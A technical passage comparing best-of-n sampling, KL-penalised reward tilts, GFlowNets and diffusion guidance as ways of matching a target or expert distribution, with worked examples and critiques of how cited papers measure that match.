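In the example, D occupies the line from 0 to 0.5, C occupies 0.5 to 0.8, and A and B share the rest. Best-of-7 therefore produces D with probability 0.5⁷ = 0.008, C with probability 0.8⁷ − 0.5⁷ = 0.202, and A and B with probability 0.395 each. Its TV from the original expert is 0.010, which is smaller than the TV for any β with the unmodified reward. Best-of-7 can't match the second expert, because it also gives A and B equal probabilities.

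The KL of best-of-7 from the base model is 0.97, below the upper bound of log 7 − 6/7 = 1.09. A tilt with the same KL has a β of about 0.236 and an average reward of 0.896, slightly above the 0.891 of best-of-7. The tilt's reward is higher because a tilt maximizes average reward at a given KL from the base. Here, best-of-7 is closer to the expert even though its average reward is lower.

Unlike a tilt, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If C's reward rose from 0.5 to 0.9, best-of-7 would produce C just as often, but the tilt at β = 0.25 would produce it 49% of the time instead of 16%. When no outputs tie and each one is very rare, the best-of-n formula is approximately base(x) × n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. This is also a tilt, but by the logarithm of the output's percentile rather than by its reward.

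The two methods coincide if the rewards happen to have the right spread. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that when rewards never tie, best-of-n equals the tilt exactly if and only if the base model's probability of a reward of at most r is

exp((r − b) / ((n − 1)β))

for every r up to a maximum b. Rewards then cluster near the maximum and thin out exponentially below it. This requires a continuous range of outputs, but a finite set can come close. For d equally likely outputs whose rewards follow the corresponding curve, the KL between the two methods is approximately n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.000016.

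More generally, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the penalised optimum as texts grow longer, if tokens are drawn independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. If the text has m tokens and the tilt may diverge from the base by δ per token, then with n = exp(mδ) the KL per token between the two methods goes to zero as m grows.

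This is weaker than a full match in the limit. If the total KL grew like the square root of m, the KL per token would still vanish, although whole texts from the two methods would become easier to tell apart. The number of draws needed also rises steeply with length. With δ = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws and one of 200 tokens needs 485 million. The theorem helps explain why best-of-n achieves a high reward for its KL, but at ordinary settings it does not establish that best-of-n samples from the tilt.

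### Weak penalties make narrow targets

For two outputs x and y, the logarithm of the ratio of their target probabilities is

log(p*(x)/p*(y)) = log(base(x)/base(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to argue that the target of penalised training often has little variety. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. If B's reward in the example were 0.99 instead of 1, this β would make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. A model that always produced A would then have a TV of less than 0.0001 from its target but 0.6 from the expert. Mode collapse relative to the expert can therefore be the correct solution to the training problem.

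Raising β restores variety only up to a point. In one simulation, two groups of good outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the higher-reward group was about 6.7 times less likely under the base model. The formula predicts that the two groups are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and that the target favours the lower-reward group above that value and the higher-reward group below it. The computed optimum switched groups between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. With many groups of good outputs, a single β will rarely balance all of them.

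When correct answers all earn the same reward, as they usually do when a model is trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, β does not change their relative probabilities. An answer that was 15 times as likely as another under the base model remains 15 times as likely in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce the number 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured.

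The experiment demonstrates collapse, but the target doesn't fully explain it. A tilt keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would eliminate the 2s only if the base model almost never produced them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but not all, so some must have settled on 2. Those runs did not reach the optimum, because tilting a base model that favours 1 can't make 2 more likely than 1.

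When the penalty is weak, missing the implied distribution makes little difference to the training objective. If the base model were evenly split between the two numbers, always producing the same one would lower the penalised score by β × log 2, which is 0.007 at β = 0.01. Random variation during training could easily outweigh a difference that small. In a simpler simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO kept both regions at every positive β they tried, as the ratio formula predicts.

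*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula: the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the tilt gives every output some probability if the base model does. The premise is correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is also nonzero, and no one would ever see that output in a sample. The corollary rules out an exactly deterministic target but still allows one that looks deterministic to anyone using the model.

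Another way to avoid a narrow target is to change the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the average-reward term and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this term, which takes careful tuning. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the four-output example, this reproduces the original expert exactly.

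GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and adjust the rewards. Their method picks the good output that the base model produces most often, and gives every other good output a reward that makes it as likely as that one in the target distribution. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then produced the two numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the method scored higher than two standard algorithms on a reward model it had not trained against (1.45 with the usual penalty, against 1.32 and 1.28). It also produced a slightly larger number of distinct kinds of answer, although one measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

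Both remedies replace the tilt with a broader target, but neither uses information about an expert. They would still make A and B equally likely, even though the expert produces A seven times as often as B.

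## Testing a model against a target known by formula

An evaluator who has a formula for the target usually can't compute Z, the constant that makes the target's probabilities sum to 1. Z is 13.64 in the four-output example with β = 0.25, but it is infeasible to compute for a language model. Several tests work without Z, but some of them can't detect outputs that the model never produces.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

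The importance weight of an output compares the target's formula with the model's own probability:

w(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / model(x).

If the model matches the target, every output has the same weight, Z, so two outputs with different weights are enough to rule out an exact match. For example, suppose a guided model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16 and 0.04, and their weights are 10.9, 18.2, 13.9 and 12.5. A has the lowest weight because the model overproduces it most, relative to the target.

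No trained model passes so strict a test, so it is more useful to ask how much the weights vary. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is n when all n samples have equal weights, and it falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates. For the model above it is about 0.95n, so reweighting 1,000 of its samples estimates an average under the target about as accurately as 950 samples from the target would.

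A model can have a high effective sample size even if it never produces some outputs. Suppose a model never produces B but keeps A, C and D in the target's proportions, with probabilities of 0.668, 0.271 and 0.061. All three weights are 8.18, so the effective sample size is perfect, although the TV from the target is 0.40. The average weight should equal Z, which is 13.64, but an evaluator who doesn't know Z has no reason to find 8.18 suspicious.

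The result can also depend on luck. If the model produces B once in 10,000 times, B's weight is about 54,600. A test on 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no B, in which case the effective sample size is 1,000. If one B appears, the effective sample size drops to 1.3.

### Bounding log Z from both sides

Samples from the target can expose a missing output, because B makes up 40% of them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine samples from the model and the target to estimate log Z and the KL divergence in both directions. The method rests on two identities:

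average of log w over the model's samples = log Z − KL(model‖target)

average of log w over the target's samples = log Z + KL(target‖model).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. The distance between them is the sum of the reverse and forward KL.

In the example, log Z is 2.61. The model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16 and 0.04 gives bounds of 2.59 and 2.64, so both divergences are about 0.03. The model that produces B once in 10,000 times gives bounds of 2.10 and 5.63. Its reverse KL is 0.51, but its forward KL is 3.01.

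To separate the two divergences, the evaluator needs a better estimate of log Z. Averaging K weights before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds. For the lower bound, all K samples come from the model, while for the upper bound, one comes from the target and the rest from the model. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows, so using either one for log Z in the identities above gives an estimate of each KL.

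K may have to be very large if good texts are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the K needed by working on unfinished texts. It extends K texts by a token, scores them, copies the promising ones and drops others, then repeats. Zhao and colleagues train a network, which they call a twist function, to predict how good an unfinished text is likely to be once complete. These predictions can also be used to adjust the next-token probabilities, so that fewer samples are wasted.

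The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target. Rejection sampling, the filtering of base-model outputs described earlier, can provide one when the target is not too far from the base model. For infilling, where a model has to write a passage that leads into a given continuation, another method takes less computation. The base model writes a passage and its continuation together, and the passage is then an exact sample from the target for that continuation.

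### What the bounds found in language models

Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on rare outputs. A 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories began each story with "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target included only stories that a classifier judged more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Plain importance sampling from the base model generally found none, so its lower bound was useless. Copying promising story fragments eventually closed the gap between the bounds, and using the twist function to help draw tokens closed it with a K orders of magnitude smaller.

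They then measured the KL divergence for several training methods on three tasks. The first was to generate toxic stories again, but the target multiplied the base probability by the classifier's probability of toxicity instead of using a cutoff. The second used GPT2-Medium to complete "I bought this" as a one-star review. The third was to write 15 tokens leading into a given 10-token continuation, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimises reverse KL here. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises forward KL, and the contrastive method trains the twist function to match the target at every token.

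| Method | Toxic stories: reverse / forward KL | One-star reviews: reverse / forward KL | Infilling: reverse / forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |

For toxic stories, the ranking depends on the direction of the KL. PPO has the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL of these three, as expected from its training objective. A forward KL of 1.32 means that the target's own stories are typically 3.7 times less likely under PPO's model than under the target. An evaluator who measured only reverse KL would have chosen PPO and missed this difference.

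The objective does not explain all the results, since DPG beats PPO on the reviews and on infilling even when measured by reverse KL, which PPO was trained to minimise. PPO's review results varied widely, with an error of 0.31 on its reverse KL. The difference is much clearer on infilling, where Zhao and colleagues attribute DPG's success to training on exact samples from the target. None of the methods matches the target on infilling. The target's passages are typically about 130 times less likely under the DPG model than under the target, and more than a million times less likely under the PPO model.

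The bounds also apply to procedures such as sequential Monte Carlo, which draws K texts and returns one. Computing the exact probability of the returned text would require summing over every possible set of K texts. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at least the sum of the two KL divergences for the returned text. A small gap is therefore good evidence of a match, but a large one might only mean that the bound is loose.

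The main limitation is that exact target samples are hardest to get when the reward is strongest. When Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity probability to the tenth power, equivalent to lowering β from 1 to 0.1, they had no exact samples, so they could show an example of the output but no upper bound. Approximate samples from the trained model would not solve the problem, because they would leave out any kind of output the model never produces, and the test would not detect the omission.

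### Checking GFlowNets against an enumerated target

In small tasks, a computer can calculate a GFlowNet's target exactly, but the probability the model assigns to an object may be harder to compute. A string of length k built by adding letters at either end can be assembled in 2ᵏ⁻¹ orders, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those orders. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the rewards of objects sampled from the model with the target's known reward distribution.

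The target's average reward is the sum of squared rewards divided by the sum of rewards. Shen and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures the squared difference between two cumulative distributions and gives extra weight to the tails. Its result closely tracked the error in the average reward, with a median R² of 0.87. Even a perfect result would show only that the model matches the target's distribution of rewards.

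GFlowNets still produced low-reward objects too often even after long training. In one task, they generated eight-letter DNA strings, which were rewarded for binding to a human protein. A standard GFlowNet drew 800,000 strings during training, more than 12 times the 65,536 that exist, yet its average reward settled at 98.0% of the target's. A variant that gave more credit to shared fragments of high-reward strings reached 100% on this task, but on the harder ten-letter task it converged to 73%, which was worse than the standard method.

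Shen and colleagues point out that developers had rarely compared a model's average reward with the target's, so a shortfall of this kind could go unnoticed. Developers often measured the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and the rewards instead. A rank correlation is 1 whenever higher-reward objects are more probable, no matter by how much. A model whose probabilities are proportional to the tenth power of the reward would therefore get a perfect rank correlation, although in the example it would almost never produce C.

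The slope of log-probability against log-reward is more informative, and it is 1 for a model that matches its target. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier GFlowNet for small molecules whose slope was 0.58. At that slope, an object with 1,000 times the reward of another is only about 55 times as likely, so the lower-reward object appears about 18 times too often relative to the higher-reward one.

*Local Search GFlowNets* addresses the shortfall by taking finished objects apart and rebuilding them during training. By default, the search continues from a rebuilt object only if its reward is higher. For molecules and eight-letter DNA strings, the paper's best variants reached between 97% and 100% of the target's average reward. On three RNA tasks, adding local search to the standard method raised this figure from 33% to 87%, from 22% to 57% and from 33% to 76%. These are large improvements, but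 the averages are still far too low to match the target. Only six of the 24 combinations of task and training method that used local search reached 100%, so even the paper's own measure does not support its claim to match the target in most cases.

The results at 100% are also doubtful because the paper caps its accuracy measure there. The paper reports all six as 100.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs. Three independent runs would be very unlikely to match the target's average so exactly, and most of them probably exceeded it and were capped. The default search favours higher rewards, which makes this more likely. The paper also offers a version that sometimes accepts lower-reward objects, using a rule intended to preserve the target, but the capped measure is unsuited to testing whether that version matches the target more closely.

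### When a small training loss guarantees a small distance

The training loss might seem to provide a simpler check, since a GFlowNet with zero loss everywhere matches its target exactly. If each object can be built in only one way, the usual loss for an object is half the square of

h(x) = log(Ẑ × model(x) / reward(x)),

where Ẑ is the model's learned estimate of the sum of rewards. The ratio reward(x)/model(x) is the importance weight for this target, so h measures how far each log-weight is from a common value. The loss is therefore another way to check that the weights are equal.

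Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, derive what a small but nonzero loss guarantees. For objects with a single building order, the argument is short. The sum of the forward and reverse KL is

Σ (model(x) − target(x)) × log(model(x)/target(x)).

Replacing the logarithm with h(x) only adds a constant to it, and the constant cancels because the differences in probability sum to zero. The sum of the two KLs is therefore at most the average of |h|, weighted by where the model and target differ, multiplied by the sum of the absolute differences. The training loss averages h² over the objects used in training instead. Accounting for this change gives

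forward KL + reverse KL ≤ c × √(2 × κ × loss).

Here c is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2. The coverage factor κ is the largest ratio of an object's share of those differences to its share of the training samples. Hu and colleagues prove the general version for objects that can be built in many orders and for the three standard GFlowNet losses.

How useful the bound is depends on the coverage factor κ. With c = 2, κ = 1 and a loss of 0.005, the two KLs sum to at most 0.2. With κ = 100 and the same c and loss, the limit rises to 2. If training never visits an object on which the model and target differ, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

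This is the same problem as with the effective sample size. Suppose the earlier target is a GFlowNet's target, and the model that produces B once in 10,000 times trains on its own samples. If Ẑ is 8.18, the loss is about 0.004, but the two KLs sum to 3.5. The same model's loss would be 9.7 if the four outputs were sampled equally often. A small loss is strong evidence only if training covered the outputs that the model might have missed.

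Hu and colleagues also study training that stops where the gradient is small. The remaining error then depends on the gradient and on a residual error that no small change to the model's parameters can correct. With good coverage and some conditions on how training changes over time, the sum of the KLs falls towards that residual error in proportion to 1/√T after T training steps. This is a reason to expect convergence, but an evaluator still needs to measure coverage, which depends on the unknown differences between the model and the target.

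### Checking guidance by reweighting returns

For diffusion and flow-matching models, a usable value of model(x) is often unavailable, so importance weights are hard to compute. Feng and colleagues used a check that avoids the problem. If the target gives each plan a probability proportional to its unguided probability times exp(return), then adding up all plans with the same return R gives

target probability of R ∝ unguided probability of R × exp(R).

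An evaluator can draw plans without guidance, weight each by exp(return), and obtain the spread of returns that guided samples should have.

For example, suppose unguided plans have returns of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct guided probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, with an average return of 1.35. A guidance method that always produced a return of 2 would have a higher average, but the TV between its returns and the target's would be 0.47. Leaving the model unguided gives a TV of 0.33, so by this measure the guidance method is worse than no guidance.

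In Feng and colleagues' planning experiments, the guidance method that averages over many samples came closest to the reweighted curve. Scores alone would not always have distinguished the methods. In one version of the Hopper task, the averaging method scored 112.7 and two approximate methods each scored 112.3. A learned model predicted the returns used in the comparison, so they were not measured outcomes, and the check only tests whether the reward distributions match.

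Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the returns are widely spread. If returns are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size of n unguided plans is n × exp(−s²). For 10,000 plans, that is about 3,700 at s = 1 but only about one at s = 3. The reweighted curve used as the target is then almost entirely noise, so a mismatch with it is weak evidence of a fault in the guidance.

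### Why guidance misses its target

To guide each step correctly, the sampler needs the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over all the ways the output might finish. A common shortcut instead scores the model's best guess at the finished output. For example, a half-finished plan might be equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with a reward of 1 either way. The correct value is then 1. But the model's best guess averages the two routes, so it runs straight into the obstacle and might have a reward of 0. In that case, the shortcut steers the sampler away from a plan that would have succeeded.

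Feng and colleagues proved that their version of this approximation has a small error when the reward changes gradually or when the output is nearly determined, as in the last steps. On two-dimensional synthetic data, gradient-based approximations clustered the samples around a few points instead of matching the target's shape. A method that is exact for ordinary diffusion models also produced a badly distorted distribution, because the flow-matching models in the test did not meet its assumptions.

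Classifier-free guidance, which is common in image generation, can miss its nominal target even with perfect networks. It uses one prediction made with the prompt and one made without it, and extrapolates from the second through the first. With a guidance weight of 2, the nominal target is proportional to

(probability with the prompt)² / (probability without the prompt).

In one example, a single coordinate follows a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 given the prompt and 2 without it. The nominal target is then a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.76. Two common kinds of sampler both produce a narrower curve than this. A sampler that adds no randomness along the way gives a standard deviation of 0.50, even with arbitrarily small steps, and one that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.66.

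The error comes from combining the two predictions at intermediate noise levels. When noise with variance t has been added, the two bell curves have variances of 1 + t and 4 + t, so the guided sampler pulls a point at x towards the center with strength

x × (2/(1 + t) − 1/(4 + t)).

The nominal target has variance 0.571, so with the same noise it would require a pull of x/(0.571 + t). The sampler's pull matches this at t = 0, but at t = 1 it is 0.80x instead of 0.64x. The difference arises because the sampler applies guidance to noisy distributions rather than adding noise to a guided distribution, so a more accurate network or smaller steps would not correct it.

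### How much range reward-trained language models lose

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the GFlowNet loss to language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. It builds on FlowRL, an earlier method with the same aim, which trains an extra network to estimate log Z for each prompt. GFlowRL replaces this network with an average computed from the group of answers that training already samples for the prompt. Both methods pull the model towards a tilt of the base model instead of only raising the average reward.

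Liu and colleagues tested whether FlowRL depends on its estimate of log Z by replacing the estimate with random noise. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks hardly changed: it was 36.2% with noise and 35.6% with the trained network. They also tested both versions on a synthetic target made of three separate bell curves in 100 dimensions. After 500 training steps, both produced nearly identical samples, which were spread almost evenly instead of forming three groups. FlowRL had beaten GRPO by about three points on the mathematics benchmarks, but this higher accuracy did not indicate that FlowRL matches a distribution in a similar number of steps.

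The noise is harmless when answers come from the current model. Adding the same constant to every term inside the squared loss then leaves the average gradient unchanged, because raising some answers' probabilities must lower others'. Apart from adjustments for answer length and outdated samples, log Z affects only how noisy the training is. The average gradient equals, up to scale, that of ordinary reward training with a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues define their standard methods, GRPO and PPO, by an objective with no penalty, so the comparison does not show whether distribution matching does better than reward training with a well-chosen penalty.

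Liu and colleagues measured variety by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how different the solutions to a mathematics problem were. They also tested programming with a different base model, using the average success rate over 16 attempts and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The last column below is the difference between the two programming measures.

| Model | Rated variety, mathematics | Average success, programming | pass@16, programming | Gain from 16 attempts |
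|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not given | 30.7% | 49.5% | 18.8 points |
| PPO | 1.15 | 35.1% | 54.5% | 19.4 points |
| GRPO | 1.21 | 32.8% | 52.3% | 19.6 points |
| FlowRL | 2.64 | 37.4% | 56.3% | 18.8 points |
| GFlowRL | 3.93 | 38.6% | 58.1% | 19.4 points |

The ratings strongly suggest that the GFlowNet-style methods produce more varied solutions than PPO and GRPO. GFlowRL leads GRPO by 2.7 points, and the standard deviation of the ratings over five runs was about 0.73 (a variance of about 0.53). But without a rating for the base model, the ratings do not show how much variety PPO and GRPO lost, or whether GFlowRL preserved or exceeded the base model's variety. A match requires the right amount of variety, so a rating of 5 could be as wrong as a rating of 1.

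The programming results show no such difference. Every trained model has a higher pass@16 than the base model, so there is no sign that reward training reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 16 attempts. All five models gain about 19 points when given 16 attempts instead of one. GFlowRL's lead in pass@16 therefore mostly reflects its higher success rate on single attempts, not a wider range of attempts.

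Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within k attempts, not how varied its correct solutions are. One model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on each attempt at every problem. Both average 50% per attempt, but with 16 independent attempts the first still solves half and the second solves nearly all. A model that writes the same correct program every time it attempts a given problem has a perfect pass@k on that problem, even if an expert would use ten different approaches.

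GFlowRL's accuracy gains have several causes. It averaged 40.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for FlowRL and 32.5% for GRPO. When Liu and colleagues removed a limit on how strongly an unusual answer can affect training, GFlowRL's average fell to 37.0%, so much of its lead over FlowRL comes from more stable training. FlowRL's gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's and GRPO's never exceeded about 6.

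GFlowRL's exact target is also unclear. Its loss divides the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't dominate. Liu and colleagues describe this as a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when answers have similar lengths. With answers of exactly L tokens, however, a loss of zero requires

log(model/base) = L × (8r − constant),

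where 8 is the default setting, equivalent to a penalty weight of 1/8. This is still a tilt, but for 1,000-token answers the effective penalty weight is 1/8,000. If correct answers differ in length, the longer ones gain more. An evaluator testing GFlowRL against the ordinary tilt at β = 1/8 would be using the wrong target.

A training run can also change its target by periodically replacing the base model in the penalty with the latest trained model. Each replacement applies the tilt again, so ten completed rounds at β = 1 lead to the same target as one round at β = 0.1. In the four-output example, this lowers C's target probability from 0.32 to 0.01. An evaluator therefore needs to know both β and which model the penalty used at each stage of training.

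A stronger pull towards the base model had little effect on correctness in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They varied the multiplier on the reward from 1 to 15, where a lower number keeps the model closer to the base. Average accuracy was 37.9% at 1, 38.2% at 8 (the best setting) and 36.4% at 15. They did not report variety at each setting, so it's unclear how much variety the stronger pull preserved.

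## Steering a weak diffusion model towards an expert

Researchers rarely have a formula for an expert's distribution, so they sometimes infer from better performance that a model has moved closer to it. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) did this with robot planners in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*. They trained a base model on poor plans and an expert model on good ones, learned a reward from the difference between the two models, and used it to steer the base model. The steered models scored higher, and the researchers took this as evidence that their plans had moved closer to the expert's. In theory, steering with this reward can make the base model fully match the expert, but the experiments measured scores, and most of the steered models still scored far below the expert.

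### The relative reward

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network estimates the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy plan rises fastest. Nuti and colleagues define the relative reward of a base model and an expert model as a function whose gradient is the expert's direction minus the base model's. Adding this gradient to the base model's direction gives the expert's.

For example, suppose a plan is a single number. The base model's plans follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the expert's follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a finished plan x, the base model's direction is −x and the expert's is 2 − x. The difference is 2 everywhere, so the relative reward is 2x plus any constant. Adding noise with variance t increases the variance of both curves to 1 + t and changes the relative reward to 2x/(1 + t), so the reward depends on the noise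 level as well as the plan.

For finished plans, the relative reward is log(expert/base) plus a constant. Tilting the base model by this reward at β = 1 gives the expert's distribution. For noisy plans, the relative reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over all the finished plans each might become. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this result for reward-tilted distributions in general. Learning the relative reward at every noise level avoids approximating the average during sampling.

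Nuti and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, exactly one correction turns the base model into the expert. They compare two denoising processes that start from the same noise and receive the same random shocks. Each process has a drift, the average direction in which it moves the plan. They assume both drifts are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the plan or the time changes the drift by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The expert's drift minus the base model's is the only Lipschitz correction that makes the base process follow the expert process at every moment, with probability 1.

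Adding this correction to the base process gives the expert's own equation, which has only one solution, so the correction works. To prove that no other correction works, suppose that one does. Subtracting the two equations cancels the random shocks and leaves the accumulated difference between the two corrections. This total is zero at every moment, so the corrections agree all along the path. They must therefore agree everywhere, because the random shocks can carry the path anywhere.

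In the theorem, the two processes turn the same noise into the same plan. This is stronger than a full match, which only requires them to produce plans with the same frequencies. Other corrections might achieve a full match.

### When no reward fits exactly

The theorem allows any correction, but a reward can only supply a gradient. This does not matter with perfect networks, because each outputs the gradient of a log-probability, so their difference is also a gradient. Real networks make errors, so their outputs may not be gradients. Suppose that a plan has two coordinates, x and y, and that the difference between the networks is (2 − 0.1y, 0.1x). The part (−0.1y, 0.1x) points around a circle. No reward has this gradient, because the reward would have to increase all the way around the circle but return to its original value at the starting point.

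Nuti and colleagues therefore use a projection, the gradient field with the smallest total squared difference from what the networks produce. In this example, over a disc centered on the origin, the projection is (2, 0) and drops the circular part. They prove that the gradient of a smooth reward can come as close to the projection as desired. Even a perfect fit to the projection leaves out the circular part, so a reward can fit the projection without matching the expert model.

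The projection also requires the squared difference between the two networks to have a finite total over all possible plans. Even the bell-curve example fails this condition, since the squared difference is 4 everywhere and its total over the whole line is infinite. In an earlier project report, also called *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti (2023) says further work could strengthen this result.

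The training loss is better behaved. It is the average, over noise levels and noisy training plans, of

‖gradient of the reward − (expert's direction − base model's direction)‖².

Each training step draws a recorded plan, adds noise to it, runs both diffusion models on the noisy plan and adjusts the reward network to reduce this loss. Training needs neither a simulator nor the true reward. In the bell-curve example, a reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 4 without noise, and the correct reward has a loss of 0. But the loss barely constrains the reward where training plans are rare, and steering may push the base model's plans there. Oertell and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers that guide a diffusion model.

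### Telling the base model and the expert apart

Nuti and colleagues first tested the learned rewards in four simulated mazes. In each maze, they trained a base model on routes between random points and eight expert models, each on routes to a different goal. Repeating the reward training with five random seeds gave 160 learned rewards. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to label routes as base or expert using only the learned reward. Accuracy averaged 83.76%, with a median of 84.49% and a range of 65.33% to 97.26%.

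With equal numbers of base and expert routes, an accuracy of 83.76% implies that the total variation distance between the base model and the expert is at least 0.68 before any steering, ignoring sampling error.

The extracted rewards also indicated the expert's goal, peaking within one grid cell of it in 78% of cases. In a smaller test with 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million, they did so in 75% of 24 cases. Agents trained from scratch on the extracted rewards earned, on average, 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that the method recovers much of what the expert was trying to do. However, Nuti and colleagues did not report steering the base model in the mazes, where its routes would have been easiest to compare with the expert's.

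Nuti and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with Safe Stable Diffusion, which uses the same network but steers its samples away from inappropriate content. The learned reward separated the two models' images with over 90% accuracy. The highest-reward images were generally harmless, while the lowest-reward ones were typically unsafe or disturbing. All the images came from prompts that tend to elicit unsafe content, so the two models may be harder to tell apart on ordinary prompts. The researchers report no images from Stable Diffusion steered by this reward.

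A reward that separates the base model from the expert does not show that a steered model resembles the expert. In the four-output example, the best classifier labels A and B as expert and C and D as base, and is right 80% of the time. It would label a model that always produces A as "expert" every time, but the expert only 80% of the time. Yet that model's total variation distance from the expert is 0.6. The original classifier was not trained to recognise the steered model's mistakes, so testing the steered model requires a new classifier.

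### Scores of the steered planners

The steering experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, whose task is to run forwards as fast as possible. The training data came from *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark that includes recorded runs of varying quality. Nuti and colleagues trained weak base models on the benchmark's low-scoring "medium-replay" runs and expert models on its expert runs. They ran each steered model 512 times for each of five random seeds.

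They also used the learned reward to steer a better model that they had not used to learn it. For comparison, they steered both models with a discriminator trained to tell base runs from expert runs.

| Model and robot | Unsteered | Steered by discriminator | Steered by relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Weak, Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Weak, Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
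| Weak, mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| Medium, Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| Medium, mean | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

Almost three-quarters of the weak models' total gain came from Walker2d. Nuti and colleagues describe the gains on all three robots as statistically significant, but if the errors they report are independent standard errors, Hopper's gain of 2.37 points is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. The Walker2d result is much stronger. The Walker2d score also rose, from 30.44 to 42.40, when they applied the same kind of reward to newly trained weak models.

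The gains on the other two robots also depended on the settings. Nuti and colleagues tried higher and lower guidance scales, and stopped the steering earlier or later in denoising. Across these settings, Hopper averaged 22.32, below its unsteered score, and HalfCheetah averaged 30.62, almost the same as without steering. Walker2d still averaged 34.35. Nuti and colleagues call the results stable, but that description fits only Walker2d.

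In principle, the discriminator has the same target as the relative reward. A perfect discriminator's log-odds that a plan came from the expert are log(expert/base) when both sources are equally common. If it learned these log-odds at every noise level, their gradient would be the gradient of the relative reward. Its weaker results therefore probably reflect poor estimates of that gradient. A classifier can label nearly every plan correctly even if its odds are badly wrong, but steering depends on how the odds change between plans. The two methods also used different settings for Hopper, where the discriminator steered only the first 10 of 20 denoising steps and the relative reward steered 19.

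### Whether a higher score means a closer match

Nuti and colleagues argue that if the learned reward improves a weak model's performance, the improvement is evidence that the reward moves the model's distribution closer to the expert's. This argument has some merit because the reward network learned only from differences between the two models, without seeing the robots' true rewards. If it had learned nothing useful about the expert, there would be little reason to expect the robots to run faster. The higher score is therefore better evidence than it would be if the training had directly maximised it, although they don't explain how they chose the guidance scale for each robot.

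But a model can score higher while moving away from the expert. Suppose two numbers, speed and posture, describe each run, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The base model averages (0, 0) and the expert averages (2, 0). If steering moves the base model's average to (0.4, 3), the robot runs faster, but its TV from the expert rises from 0.68 to 0.91.

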